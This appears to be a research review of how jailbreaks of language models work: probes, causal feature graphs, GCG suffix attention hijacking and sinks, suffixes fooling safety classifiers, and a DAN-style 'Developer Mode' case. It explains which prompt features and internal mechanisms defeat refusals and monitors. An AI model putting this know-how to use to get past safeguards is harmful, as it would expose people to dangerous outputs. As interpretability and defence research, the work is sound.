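For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) rewrote 300 harmful requests with each of 35 attack methods, including role-play, encodings and unusual reply formats. Together with the original requests, this made 10,800 prompts. Because every request appears with every method, differences between requests can't explain why one method works better than another. Kumar and Ahuja later reused the dataset to explain individual jailbreaks.

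They ran the prompts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and another model judged whether each reply was harmful. The median success rate of a method ranged from 2% for Llama-3.2-3B to 26% for Ministral-8B. They then trained probes to predict success from the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. The linear probe computes

p(success) = σ(w · x + b)

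where x is the averaged activation, w and b are learned, and σ converts log-odds to a probability. They also trained two non-linear probes, a small network with eight hidden units (the MLP probe) and a small transformer.

Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes exceeded 80% for both Llama models and Ministral and reached at least 70% for Gemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. But the balanced sets must have been much smaller than 10,800. For Llama-3.2-3B, no method worked more than 14% of the time and half of the methods worked at most 2% of the time, so there were fewer than 1,000 successes.

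The training and test sets also contained the same attack methods. If one method works 90% of the time and another 10%, a probe that only recognises the method can be right 90% of the time by predicting success for the first and failure for the second, without detecting anything about why either method works. A useful baseline would predict success from the names of the method and the request alone.

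Kirch and colleagues tested for this problem by training probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out a different one each time. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many individual probes did worse than guessing. Ministral, which had no explicit safety training, was an exception. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

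The result fits that conclusion, but it would also occur if the probes had mostly learned to recognise methods. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts. These probes were over 98% accurate on familiar datasets but recognised only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two unseen harmful datasets. Simple classifiers based on word counts did nearly as well on the familiar data. When GPT-4o replaced the harmful content but kept the grammar, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, the probes called only 8% to 37% of the new prompts harmless. They called 83% to 100% of these prompts harmless after paraphrasing, so they had evidently learned much about how harmful prompts are phrased.

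Low accuracy on new data can also exaggerate a probe's failure, because the probe may still rank successful attacks above failed ones but put the dividing line in the wrong place. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, therefore measured ranking when they tested probes for malicious prompts on unseen datasets. In an earlier study they cite, ranking scores fell by 8 to 16 points on unseen data, much less than the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues observed, though the datasets differed. Adding a short instruction to classify the prompt raised ranking scores by up to about 4 points, even when the two classes were called "A" and "B". A probe's results depend on where and how it reads the activations, so its failure on a new attack doesn't prove that the attacks have nothing in common. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be shared features their probes couldn't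 detect.

### Changing what the probe detects

To test whether the probes had found anything that influences the model, Kirch and colleagues changed the activations in its middle layer. With the linear probe, they moved every token's activation h by a fixed amount:

h′ = h ± αw

With the non-linear probes, they repeatedly moved h a small step in the direction that most reduced the gap between the probe's prediction and a target value:

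h′ = h − η · ∂L/∂h

Here L measures the gap and η is the step size. The direction is the same for every prompt in a linear probe but depends on the current activation in a non-linear one, so restoring refusal may take a different change in a role-play prompt than in an encoded prompt.

Kirch and colleagues tested the changes on 100 plain harmful requests, using only settings that had little effect on scores in a general knowledge test. Pushing the MLP probe's prediction towards success nearly doubled the rate of harmful replies, and pushing it towards failure reduced the rate more than doing the same with the other two probes. They take the MLP probe's stronger and more reliable effects as evidence that the model represents the relevant features non-linearly.

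That inference is less well supported than the result itself. The transformer probe is also non-linear, but interventions based on it were less effective than those based on the MLP probe. The MLP method could also adjust the size of the change to each activation, while the linear method could not. Kirch and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings in each direction for the MLP probe and only five for the linear one. Using the MLP probe's target-seeking procedure with the linear probe would be a fairer test.

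The probes' predictions add little support for non-linearity. Kirch and colleagues also tested each probe on layers other than the one it was trained on. The MLP probe's mean accuracy was only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points higher than the linear probe's, and the transformer probe did worse than the linear one in four of the five models.

The interventions show that the model's compliance depends on something related to what the MLP probe measures. But the 100 test requests contained no jailbreak text, and the intervention changed every token, whereas the probe was trained only on the last token of the prompt. The jailbreaks in the dataset might therefore have worked in some other way.

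Even if the attacks did work through the features that the probe detects, those features may not have names. Each of the MLP's eight hidden units combines thousands of numbers, and training rewards any combination that predicts success. A unit might respond to a mixture of persona, length and punctuation. Kirch and colleagues say that the precise nature of the features remains unclear.

### A causal graph of named features

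In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with features that people can name. Their system, Causal Analyst, is designed to learn which of these features cause a jailbreak. They combined 100 attack templates (reusable texts with a gap for the request, unrelated to the chat template) with 50 harmful requests and ran the resulting 5,000 prompts on seven models, giving 35,000 attempts.

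They described the prompts by 37 features. Simple programs computed some of these, such as template length and the proportion of distinct words, and GPT-4o labelled others, such as whether the prompt has a commanding tone. A language model also assigned each reply one or more of five types: harmful, warning, refusing, guiding and neutral. A second component, built around the DAG-GNN algorithm, then learned a graph with arrows between features and from features to reply types.

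Pan and colleagues list five main direct causes of a harmful reply: the type of encryption, a positive character (an admirable persona given to the model), a background task, the number of task steps and the amount of background information. They emphasise the positive character and the number of steps. But they list the same five features as the main direct causes of a warning, and four of them as main direct causes of a refusal. The list doesn't show whether each feature makes a type of reply more or less likely, so it doesn't explain why one prompt succeeds and another fails.

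### How an algorithm draws arrows

Causal discovery tries to infer cause and effect from data that nobody produced by intervening. Suppose A and C are associated, but the association disappears once we know B. As *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience* explains, three different graphs predict this pattern:

A → B → C, A ← B → C, A ← B ← C

More data of the same kind can't distinguish them. A collider, A → B ← C, is different because A and C are unrelated until we take B into account. Suppose half of all templates have a persona, an independent half have numbered steps, and an attack works if it has either. Across all attacks, having a persona is unrelated to having steps, but a successful attack without a persona must have steps. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* describes how algorithms use this difference to decide which way arrows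 point.

The inference needs several assumptions. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect once its direct causes are known. Faithfulness means that any independence between variables comes from the structure of the graph, not from two effects that happen to cancel out. *Kernel-Based Independence Tests for Causal Structure Learning on Functional Data* defines causal sufficiency as the absence of unobserved variables that influence two or more of the observed ones.

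DAG-GNN doesn't test for independence directly. It looks for a matrix A of arrow weights that helps reconstruct the data well while satisfying

trace[(I + αA∘A)^m] − m = 0

where m is the number of variables, I is the identity matrix, α is a positive constant, and A∘A squares each weight. The left side is zero only if no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. This rules out loops, but a loop-free graph that fits the data well may still have the wrong arrows.

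*Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (Kaiser and Sipos, 2021) shows that the results of NOTEARS, the method on which DAG-GNN builds, can depend on the units of measurement. When one variable is an exact multiple of another, NOTEARS treats the one with the smaller variance as the cause, so changing a unit from metres to centimetres can reverse the arrow. DAG-GNN measures fit differently, so the example may not apply to it exactly. *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024) reports the counterargument that rescaling breaks an assumption of NOTEARS and that the original scales may contain causal information. That argument doesn't help much with prompts, because a token count and a yes-or-no label have no natural common scale.

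Pan and colleagues limited the graph to 628 of 1,764 possible arrows before learning it, and allowed arrows from features to replies but not the reverse. This is reasonable because the prompt comes before the reply. The algorithm's main task was therefore to identify which features affect the reply directly, which is hard when features usually occur together.

Some arrows between features are hard to believe. One path in the paper runs from template length to commanding tone to a harmful reply. If the first arrow were causal, lengthening a template would tend to make its tone more commanding, but a writer can easily lengthen one with polite sentences. More likely, the people who wrote long templates also tended to give orders.

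### One hundred templates

Suppose one template asks the model to play a gardener and complete five steps, and another has no persona and a single step. If the first works 60% of the time and the second 10%, either the persona or the number of steps could explain the difference. Running both templates with 50 requests on seven models gives 700 attempts but doesn't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require a template with the persona and one step, or one with five steps and no persona.

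The real dataset has the same problem on a larger scale. Features that describe the template keep the same values in all 350 attempts that use it, so the 35,000 attempts contain at most 100 combinations of these features. A common formula for the effective number of independent attempts is

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of attempts, m is now the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts with the same template. With N = 35,000 and m = 350, n_eff is about 975 if ρ = 0.1 and about 200 if ρ = 0.5.

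Ignoring this makes weak associations look certain. Pan and colleagues compared their graph with one from PC, a standard algorithm, which they set to test associations at the 5% level. With 35,000 independent attempts, a correlation just over 0.01 passes such a test, but with 100 attempts it would need to be about 0.2. They favour their own graph partly because its 213 arrows fall between PC's 174 and another algorithm's 381, but a moderate number of arrows isn't evidence that they are right.

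Unmeasured features are another likely source of error. A skilled author may write clear instructions, choose an admirable persona and divide the task into steps. If only the clarity affects the model, the persona and the steps will still correlate with success. The selection of templates can also create associations between features, because many templates came from public sources and people tend to share attacks that work. As in the collider example, a shared template without a persona is then more likely to have some other effective feature.

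Errors in the labels could lead the analysis to credit the wrong feature. If GPT-4o often misses personas, and templates with personas are usually long, the analysis may give length an arrow that belongs to the persona, because length is measured exactly. Pan and colleagues checked some labels by hand but don't report how often the labels were wrong. "Harmful" is also broader here than in most jailbreak studies, since the instructions for judging harm refer to Chinese laws and values, and one example of a harmful reply merely insults a celebrity.

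The seven models date from August 2023 to October 2024, and developers may since have trained models to refuse well-known templates regardless of the templates' features. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the study also leaves out adversarial suffixes and other optimised attacks.

### Did anyone change one feature at a time?

Pan and colleagues tested their graph by randomly reassigning the replies to prompts and relearning it. The number of arrows fell from 213 to 78, and the F1 score for predicting reply types from prompts fell from 0.81 to 0.66. This shows that many of the arrows depend on real associations in the data. But the test can't show which associations are causal, because shuffling breaks causal and misleading ones alike. If steps predict success only because skilled authors use them, the arrow from steps to success will still disappear.

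A stricter test would shuffle whole templates, giving each one the features of another while keeping its full record of successes and failures. If the algorithm still found many arrows from features to replies, the original arrows could easily have appeared because there were only 100 templates.

In the other test, a language model rewrote the prompts to strengthen one named feature at a time, and the success rate rose by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points on four models. Adding meaningless padding of about the same length raised the rate by at most 1 point on one of the two models tested and slightly lowered it on the other, so length alone probably doesn't explain the increase.

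The rewriting model may have changed more than the named feature, however, because it had learned from whole jailbreak prompts and could have added other elements typical of them. In the printed example for the number of task steps, the new step also dictates part of the reply's wording. Pan and colleagues compared the rewrites only with padding, not with rewrites that strengthened a feature the graph doesn't list as a direct cause. If such rewrites worked equally well, the improvement would be due to rewriting in general and wouldn't show whether the graph's arrows are correct.

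## Interventions on attention and activations under adversarial suffixes

The internal effects of an adversarial suffix are easier to study than those of most jailbreaks, because researchers can add or remove the suffix without changing the request. Suppose a chat model refuses to answer "What could I put in my neighbour's tea so that he never wakes up?" but answers when an unreadable string follows the question. The model processes the question, the suffix and the post-instruction tokens in that order, then starts its reply. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the suffix can't change the activations at the question's tokens. It can affect the reply only if the post-instruction tokens or the reply tokens attend to it.

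### The path from the suffix to the reply

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested which of these paths matters. They studied suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the automated search used in most research on the subject. On Gemma-2-2B, a small chat model from Google, they combined 1,200 suffixes with 741 harmful requests, for 889,200 possible prompts. Some suffixes worked on only a few requests, while others were much more universal, meaning they also worked on many requests they had not been optimised for.

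The first experiment used attention knockout to stop the post-instruction tokens from attending to the suffix. The attack needed this path. Part of that result follows from the model's architecture. If the post-instruction tokens can't attend to the suffix in any layer, the first word of the reply can't depend on the suffix's content, and the model should begin much as it would after the plain question. The reply tokens could still attend to the suffix directly, so the knockout also shows that this second path is too weak to make the attack succeed on its own. That fits the finding of Qi and colleagues that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply.

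Next they used activation patching on 300 matched pairs of prompts to test whether the path alone is enough to cause a jailbreak. They copied what a successful suffix passes to the post-instruction tokens into a run where the attack would otherwise have failed, and this mostly reproduced the jailbreak. This result is more informative than the previous one because the model's design doesn't guarantee it. It shows that a long harmful answer usually doesn't need the suffix's influence at every word, though some jailbreaks depend on something other than this path.

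### The dominance score

The knockout and the patching show that the path matters, but they don't measure how strongly a given suffix uses it. For this, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculate a dominance score. At any position, an attention head adds up contributions from that position and the earlier ones. The contribution from position j is the head's attention weight on j multiplied by the vector that the head copies from j. Let y_j be this contribution at the last post-instruction token, summed over all heads in a layer, and let y be the total over all positions. Dominance is the extent to which y comes from a particular group of tokens S, such as the suffix, and one way to write it is

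D(S) = (Σ y_j) · y / ‖y‖²

where the sum runs over the tokens in S. The dot product counts only the part of the group's contribution that points the same way as the total. Dividing by ‖y‖² makes the scores of all the groups add up to 1.

Suppose each vector has two numbers. The suffix contributes (3, 1), the question about the tea (0, 1) and the template (1, 0), so y = (4, 2) and ‖y‖² = 20. The suffix scores (3·4 + 1·2)/20 = 0.7, the question 0.1 and the template 0.2. A score can exceed 1 if another group has a negative score. If the suffix contributed (5, 1), the question (−1, 1) and the template nothing, the total would still be (4, 2), but the suffix would score 1.1 and the question −0.1.

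Attention weights alone could give quite a different result. If a head gives the suffix a weight of 0.6 and the question 0.4, the suffix seems to matter more. But if their vectors point in the same direction and the question's is ten times as long, the suffix contributes 0.6 and the question 4, so the suffix's dominance is only 0.13.

GCG suffixes were unusually dominant at the last positions before the reply, an effect Ben-Tov and colleagues call attention hijacking. More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between the two properties was ρ = 0.55 across 1,200 suffixes. This is very unlikely to be chance, but the relationship is only moderate (ρ² is about 0.30), so suffixes with similar dominance must often differ in how widely they work. A longer or luckier search might also make suffixes both more dominant and more universal, without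 one property causing the other.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found evidence that hijacking helps cause attacks to succeed. When they weakened it while the model ran, attack success fell by at least half, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The small loss matters because a generally damaged model would also fail to give useful answers to harmful requests. Where success only halved, half of the previously successful attacks still worked, either because the weakening was incomplete or because those suffixes have other ways of working.

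### Attention sinks

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) links the heavy attention that adversarial suffixes draw to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens. Sinks also occur in ordinary text, often at the start-of-text marker, punctuation marks and chat-template tokens. Tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to become sinks too, and weakening the influence of these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84% in relative terms. The result held for several models and several kinds of suffix attack.

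Sinks and hijacking overlap, but a sink is defined by the attention it receives, whereas dominance also depends on what the heads copy from it. A sink could therefore help a jailbreak either by drawing attention away from the question about the tea or by passing on a vector that works against refusal.

The paper favours the second explanation. It reports that the sink tokens shift activations along the model's refusal direction, and that these shifts accumulate across layers until the activations are much less aligned with refusal. To separate the two effects, a researcher could keep the attention weights fixed and remove the vectors that the heads copy from the sinks. If the model still complied, the loss of attention to the question would be enough to explain the attack.

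### Early neurons in safety classifiers

Attention moves information between positions, so another part of the model may have to compute the information that attention carries from the suffix. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) traces how GCG suffixes fool four safety classifiers, BERT-family models that decide whether a text is harmful. Activation patching and a related method, attribution patching, revealed the same two stages in all four.

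The signal first forms in MLP neurons in the early layers, at the suffix's positions. It then reaches the rest of the text through attention, which depends on the suffix's keys, the lists of numbers that determine how strongly other positions attend to it. Separate searches converged on the same small set of neurons. The researchers also worked out what these neurons respond to and used this to write readable texts that fool a classifier. This is a demanding test of their interpretations, because a wrong one would be unlikely to produce a readable text that works. The same weaknesses carried over to NemoGuard safety monitors, which are about ten times larger.

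These findings and earlier work's focus on attention hijacking seem to describe successive stages of an attack, though the paper contrasts them. A suffix token's keys and values are computed from its activations, which include the output of earlier MLPs. Neurons at suffix tokens can affect the reply only through attention, so Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockout, which blocks attention to the suffix, would stop the attack whether or not MLPs had prepared the signal. Likewise, blanking those neurons could stop an attack that also needs attention to deliver the signal.

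The accounts would conflict only if one of them were meant to explain the whole mechanism. A head in the first layer reads the token embeddings before any MLP has processed them, so an attack that worked entirely through first-layer heads wouldn't need an MLP to form its signal. To test whether early MLPs contribute in a chat model, a researcher could replace their outputs at the suffix positions with average values. If the suffix's dominance then fell, the MLP neurons would be an earlier stage of the hijacking.

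Until someone does this, it is risky to assume that a chat model works like the classifiers. BERT models read in both directions, so a suffix can change the activations at "neighbour" and "tea", which it can't do in a chat model if it comes after those words. A classifier also gives a single label, while a chat model has to start a reply and keep it going. The first stage could carry over fairly easily, because both kinds of model process a token with MLPs before most of their attention layers read it, but the second stage must at least work differently.

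### Does the model still recognise the harm?

Researchers disagree about whether hijacking stops the model from recognizing that the question is harmful or only stops that recognition from leading to a refusal.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single direction has a strong effect on refusal. Arditi and colleagues then generated 100 suffixes of 20 tokens, each for a different harmful request, and found one that worked on many requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. They tested it on 128 requests, with a random suffix as the control, and found that it heavily suppressed the refusal direction. They did not analyse more suffixes and models because suffixes that worked on many requests were hard to find.

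Later researchers studied other jailbreaks and often found that they make the model's internal representations of harmful prompts more like those of harmless ones. Even when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal direction, the model may still represent the request as harmful. Researchers usually compute this direction by comparing activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, so it could reflect the harm in the request, the coming refusal or both. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the model represents harm and refusal partly separately.

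A suffix cannot completely erase the information in the question, because it leaves the activations at the question's words unchanged. It can only prevent later positions from receiving or using that information, so the disagreement is about what happens at those positions.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that signs of harm survive at the end of the prompt too. They studied Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B under several kinds of attack, including GCG and PAIR. Out of about 10,000 attack attempts, they kept those where the model refused the plain request but answered the attack version. For each attention head, they measured how much its output at the end of the prompt contributes to the refusal direction in a middle layer, and compared the results for different kinds of input with the overlap coefficient

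OVL = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

where p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of the head's score on two kinds of input. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. Yin and colleagues first selected heads whose scores for harmless and refused harmful requests overlapped by less than half. Most of these heads behaved much the same under attack. The heads whose scores changed a lot (again an overlap of less than half) fell into two groups. Attacks suppressed the "compromised" heads, which were mostly in the first four layers, and made the "safety-aligned" heads, mostly in the middle layers, more active than they were for a plain harmful request.

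They then tested the compromised heads on harmful requests without any attack, by pushing the heads' outputs against refusal:

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests paired with successful attacks | 176 | 378 |
| Compromised heads | 21 | 20 |
| Safety-aligned heads | 17 | 19 |
| Harmful replies after changing 8 compromised heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| Harmful replies after changing all compromised heads | 99.5% | 83.7% |
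| Harmful replies after changing as many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

Without the change, the models gave almost no harmful replies, so suppressing a few heads is enough to produce a jailbreak. Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only in this way. The random control is less strict than it looks because most compromised heads are in the earliest layers, where a change can affect everything that follows, and random heads will often be later. The size of the push also varies with each head's weights. Random heads from the same layers, with pushes of the same size, would make a better comparison. Testing the safety-aligned heads in the same way would also help. If pushing them against refusal also produced jailbreaks, the difference between the groups would matter less.

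The method for tracing the refusal direction back to early heads raises another problem. As printed, the calculation passes the direction through the attention heads of each layer in turn. It leaves out the MLPs, and it ignores that a head's output also reaches later layers directly, because each layer adds to what is already there. The scores for heads in the first few layers might therefore miss much of what those heads contribute to refusal. The intervention still worked, but these omissions make the labels "compromised" and "safety-aligned" less secure.

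### Harmful words and attack words

Yin and colleagues also split each head's score between the words of the original request and the words that the attack had added. The contribution of token k is

z_k = A_k · (v_k · r − μ) / σ

Here A_k is the attention weight on the k-th token from the end of the prompt, v_k is the vector that the head reads from that token, and r is the direction in which the head's output contributes to refusal. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projection on harmless inputs, so a harmless input scores 0 on average.

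The harmful words contributed about the same to the compromised heads as to the safety-aligned ones, with medians between −0.15 and 0.15. But the attack's words had a median contribution of about −1.5 in the compromised heads and +1.5 in the safety-aligned heads. Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks suppress some heads without erasing the model's representation of harm, which the safety-aligned heads sustain.

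A less reassuring interpretation of these numbers is that the safety-aligned heads detect prompts that look like jailbreaks rather than requests that are harmful. Under attack, they responded strongly to the words around the harmful words but hardly at all to the harmful words themselves. We could test this by putting a harmless question, such as the gardener's question about weeds, into the same attack text. If the heads were just as active, they would be responding to the attack's wording.

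The tiny contribution of the harmful words may itself be a sign of hijacking. When the attack text is long, the end of the prompt can attend very little to the request. The model would still represent the harm at the request's own words, but little of that information would reach the point where the reply begins.

The evidence that the safety-aligned heads sustain activity in the middle layers is also limited. Yin and colleagues averaged the absolute size of the mid-layer heads' scores, which counts a push against refusal the same as a push towards it:

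| Input | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | 0.0086 | 0.397 |
| Successful attack | 0.0062 | 0.222 |
| Successful attack, safety-aligned heads suppressed | 0.0053 | 0.181 |

The attacks removed 28% of the average activity in Llama-3 and 44% in Llama-2. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads then removed 14% and 18% of what was left, respectively. These heads clearly contribute, but most of the remaining activity came from elsewhere, and part of it may have pointed away from refusal.

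A detector that flags harmful prompts from the model's activations provides better evidence that a signal survives. Across ten datasets, its average F1 score for Qwen-7B was 0.860, compared with 0.506 when the model's refusals served as the detector. The activations therefore often contain information about harm that the model doesn't act on. But the detector uses many more components than the safety-aligned heads, so it doesn't test those heads specifically. It also did less well on Llama-2, one of the two models in which Yin and colleagues had identified the heads. On two of the three adversarial datasets, its F1 score for Llama-2 was slightly lower than that of the model's refusals (0.797 against 0.832, and 0.880 against 0.885).

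The disagreement may come partly from grouping different attacks together. There is good evidence that a suffix weakens the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, but it is still unclear whether a separate harm signal survives there. When an attack rewords the request instead, the model may never properly register the harm. Zhao and colleagues' detector missed many persuasively reworded requests, which is some evidence for this.

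### Why a suffix works on other requests and models

A suffix often works on requests, and sometimes on models, that it wasn't optimised for. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models (Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B). They tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 attempts per model. A language model judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of them agreed with 98.65% of its labels.

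Three numbers describe each attempt. Let r be the refusal direction, a the activation at the end of the plain request, and a′ the activation once the suffix is added. The starting level is a · r. The push is a · r − a′ · r, or how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal. The orthogonal shift is the size of the activation's change perpendicular to r.

They fitted a logistic regression for success that allowed each request and each suffix its own adjustment. Each weight below is the change in the log-odds of success when a number rises by one standard deviation:

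| | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

All of these are statistically significant except the starting level for Llama 3.2. The push was the strongest predictor everywhere except in Vicuna. For Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by e^1.34, or about 3.8. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and the direction of its effect varied between models.

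Ball and colleagues treat the starting level and the push as separate factors, but success could depend only on where the activation ends up, a′ · r. This end point equals the starting level minus the push, so a regression that includes both would give the starting level a negative weight and the push a positive one, which is the pattern in the table. For example, a request that starts at 10 and is pushed down by 6 ends at 4, as does one that starts at 7 and is pushed down by 3, so both would be equally likely to succeed. When Ball and colleagues tested the starting level without the push, it was significant only in Vicuna.

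Another reason to treat Vicuna separately is that it answers some harmful requests even without a suffix. Ball and colleagues left such requests out of their charts of transfer, but 990,000 attempts per model is the count with all 100 requests included, so Vicuna's regression probably counts as successes some requests that the model would have answered anyway. These requests presumably start at a low level of refusal, which could be why the starting level seems to matter so much in Vicuna.

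Ball and colleagues measured the push just before the reply begins, so the measurement partly reflects whether the model is about to refuse or comply, and it should predict a suffix's success well. It is better evidence of what a successful suffix does to a model than of why that suffix, among thousands, works.

Similar requests shared successful suffixes slightly more often than dissimilar ones in all four models, but similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in the outcome. Differences between individual requests and suffixes explained much more. This is what we would expect if suffixes acted mainly on a refusal mechanism that many topics share. If they exploited the topic of a request instead, a suffix made for one question about poison should work best on other questions about poison.

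The evidence on transfer between models is much more limited, because the analysis covers only one pair of models, with 9,900 attempts in each direction. Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 succeeded so rarely that none of the three numbers had a significant effect. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned model, and suffixes that work on it may well be more powerful. But Qwen was also the model on which suffixes transferred most easily between requests, so almost any suffix might do better there. A fairer comparison would test both sets of suffixes on the same model.

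Even then, we wouldn't know why a string chosen to affect Llama 3.2 also pushes Qwen's activations away from refusal. The two models might have learned similar reactions to certain tokens from similar training text, or both might tend to treat the same kinds of token as attention sinks. Measuring each suffix's dominance in both models would be a useful start. If the suffixes that transfer dominate the end of the prompt in both models, and those that don't transfer dominate it only in the model they were made for, hijacking would help explain transfer between models as well as between requests.

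## Explaining a single failure through internal features

The regressions on adversarial suffixes describe what successful attacks tend to have in common but don't explain why a particular jailbreak worked. Suppose a model refuses to answer "What could I put in my neighbour's tea so that he never wakes up?" but answers when the same question comes at the end of a long role-play prompt. Researchers could explain this failure by identifying a few internal features that differ between the two runs and showing that restoring their values from the first run brings back the refusal.

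### Changing one feature at a time

Kumar and Ahuja designed their method, LOCA, to find such a list and keep it short. It compares the refused request with the successful jailbreak at one layer of the model, using the features of a sparse autoencoder for that layer:

1. Match the tokens. If the question about the tea has 15 tokens and the role-play prompt has 150, LOCA repeats each of the question's activations ten times, so that every token in the jailbreak has a partner. The post-instruction tokens are the same in both prompts and pair up one to one.
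2. For every feature at every token of the jailbreak, estimate what would happen if the feature had the strength it has at the partner token.
3. Make the change with the best estimate and run the rest of the model.
4. Recompute all the estimates and repeat, up to 20 times in the experiments.

The estimate in step 2 is

d(i, v) = [∇KL(p_o ‖ p_j) · v] × [(h_o − h_j) · v]

Here p_o and p_j are the model's probabilities for the first reply token after the original request and after the jailbreak, v is the feature's direction, h_j is the activation at token i of the jailbreak, and h_o is the activation at its partner. The gradient is taken with respect to h_j. The first bracket is the rate at which the KL divergence changes as the feature gets stronger, and the second is how far the feature has to move. If a harm-related feature has a strength of 0.5 in the jailbreak and 2 in the plain question,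 and each unit lowers the divergence by 2, then d = −2 × 1.5 = −3. LOCA picks the most negative value and changes the activation only along that direction:

h_new = h_j + [(h_o − h_j) · v] v

Recomputing the estimates matters when features have overlapping effects. Suppose two features both have an estimate of −3, but changing either one is enough to restore the refusal. Once LOCA has changed one, the other's estimate moves towards zero. A method that ranks the features only once would still change the other feature next, even though this would have little further effect.

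Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' dataset. They counted the refusal as restored when the most likely first token matched that of the original refusal:

| Model | Layer at which the method works well | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 6–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36 onwards | 9 |

Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. That comparison is a little unfair, because they were designed to steer every token at once, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to change single tokens. Their comparison of LOCA with weakened versions of itself on Gemma-2 is a better test. LOCA did worse when it averaged the gradient over all tokens or ranked the changes only once.

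Success at a late layer is also less informative than success at an early one. The closer a layer is to the output, the more directly its last activation determines the first word of the reply, so at a late layer, copying a few features from the refusal run should work almost regardless of how the jailbreak operated. Layer 7 is about a fifth of the way through Llama, but layer 22 in Qwen and layer 36 in Gemma-3 are both past the halfway point.

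### Which tokens the method changes

At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's prompt. At layer 7 its changes were not strongly concentrated in either the prompt or the post-instruction tokens, and by layer 15 they were more often in the post-instruction tokens. Results for Gemma-2 were similar. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal forms at the post-instruction tokens, and it suggests that the information used there comes from the user's prompt.

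Kumar and Ahuja also sorted the changed tokens into words and punctuation. The earlier layers showed no clear preference, but at layer 15 nearly all the changes were to punctuation. This is partly because they count every post-instruction token as punctuation, but they also found changes at punctuation marks inside the prompt. The activation at a full stop can contain information from all the text before it, so a change there doesn't mean that the full stop, rather than the words before it, caused the jailbreak.

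When Kumar and Ahuja paired the tokens of the two prompts at random, LOCA did about as well on Llama as with their usual scheme. They suspect that most tokens in a refused request have activations in the same "safety" region, so any of them can serve as the match. If so, LOCA's explanations show that a feature is weaker or stronger in the jailbreak than it generally is in a refused request, not that a word in the jailbreak lacks something its counterpart in the plain request has.

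### Two explanations of one jailbreak

As a case study, Kumar and Ahuja took a prompt from AutoDAN that told Llama it was in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. They ran LOCA at two layers and looked up what kind of text usually activates each feature it changed:

| Layer | Token | Change in strength | What usually activates the feature | KL divergence afterwards |
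|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant" in the template | +1.50 | Harmful requests | 0.77 |
| 11 | Punctuation in the prompt | −1.48 | Requests for code | 0.04 |
| 3 | Part of "fabricating" | −0.79 | Generic text, no clear pattern | 4.03 |
| 3 | "assistant" in the template | −0.39 | Newsletters, cookies and log-ins | 2.71 |
| 3 | Punctuation in the prompt | −0.87 | Text about chemical companies | 0.99 |
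| 3 | A full stop in the prompt | −1.20 | Text about chemical companies | 0.77 |
| 3 | The marker that ends the user's turn | +0.70 | Mostly harmless questions | 0.40 |

In the layer 11 explanation, the jailbreak weakened a feature for harmful requests and made the prompt look like a harmless request for code. Two changes were enough to undo this.

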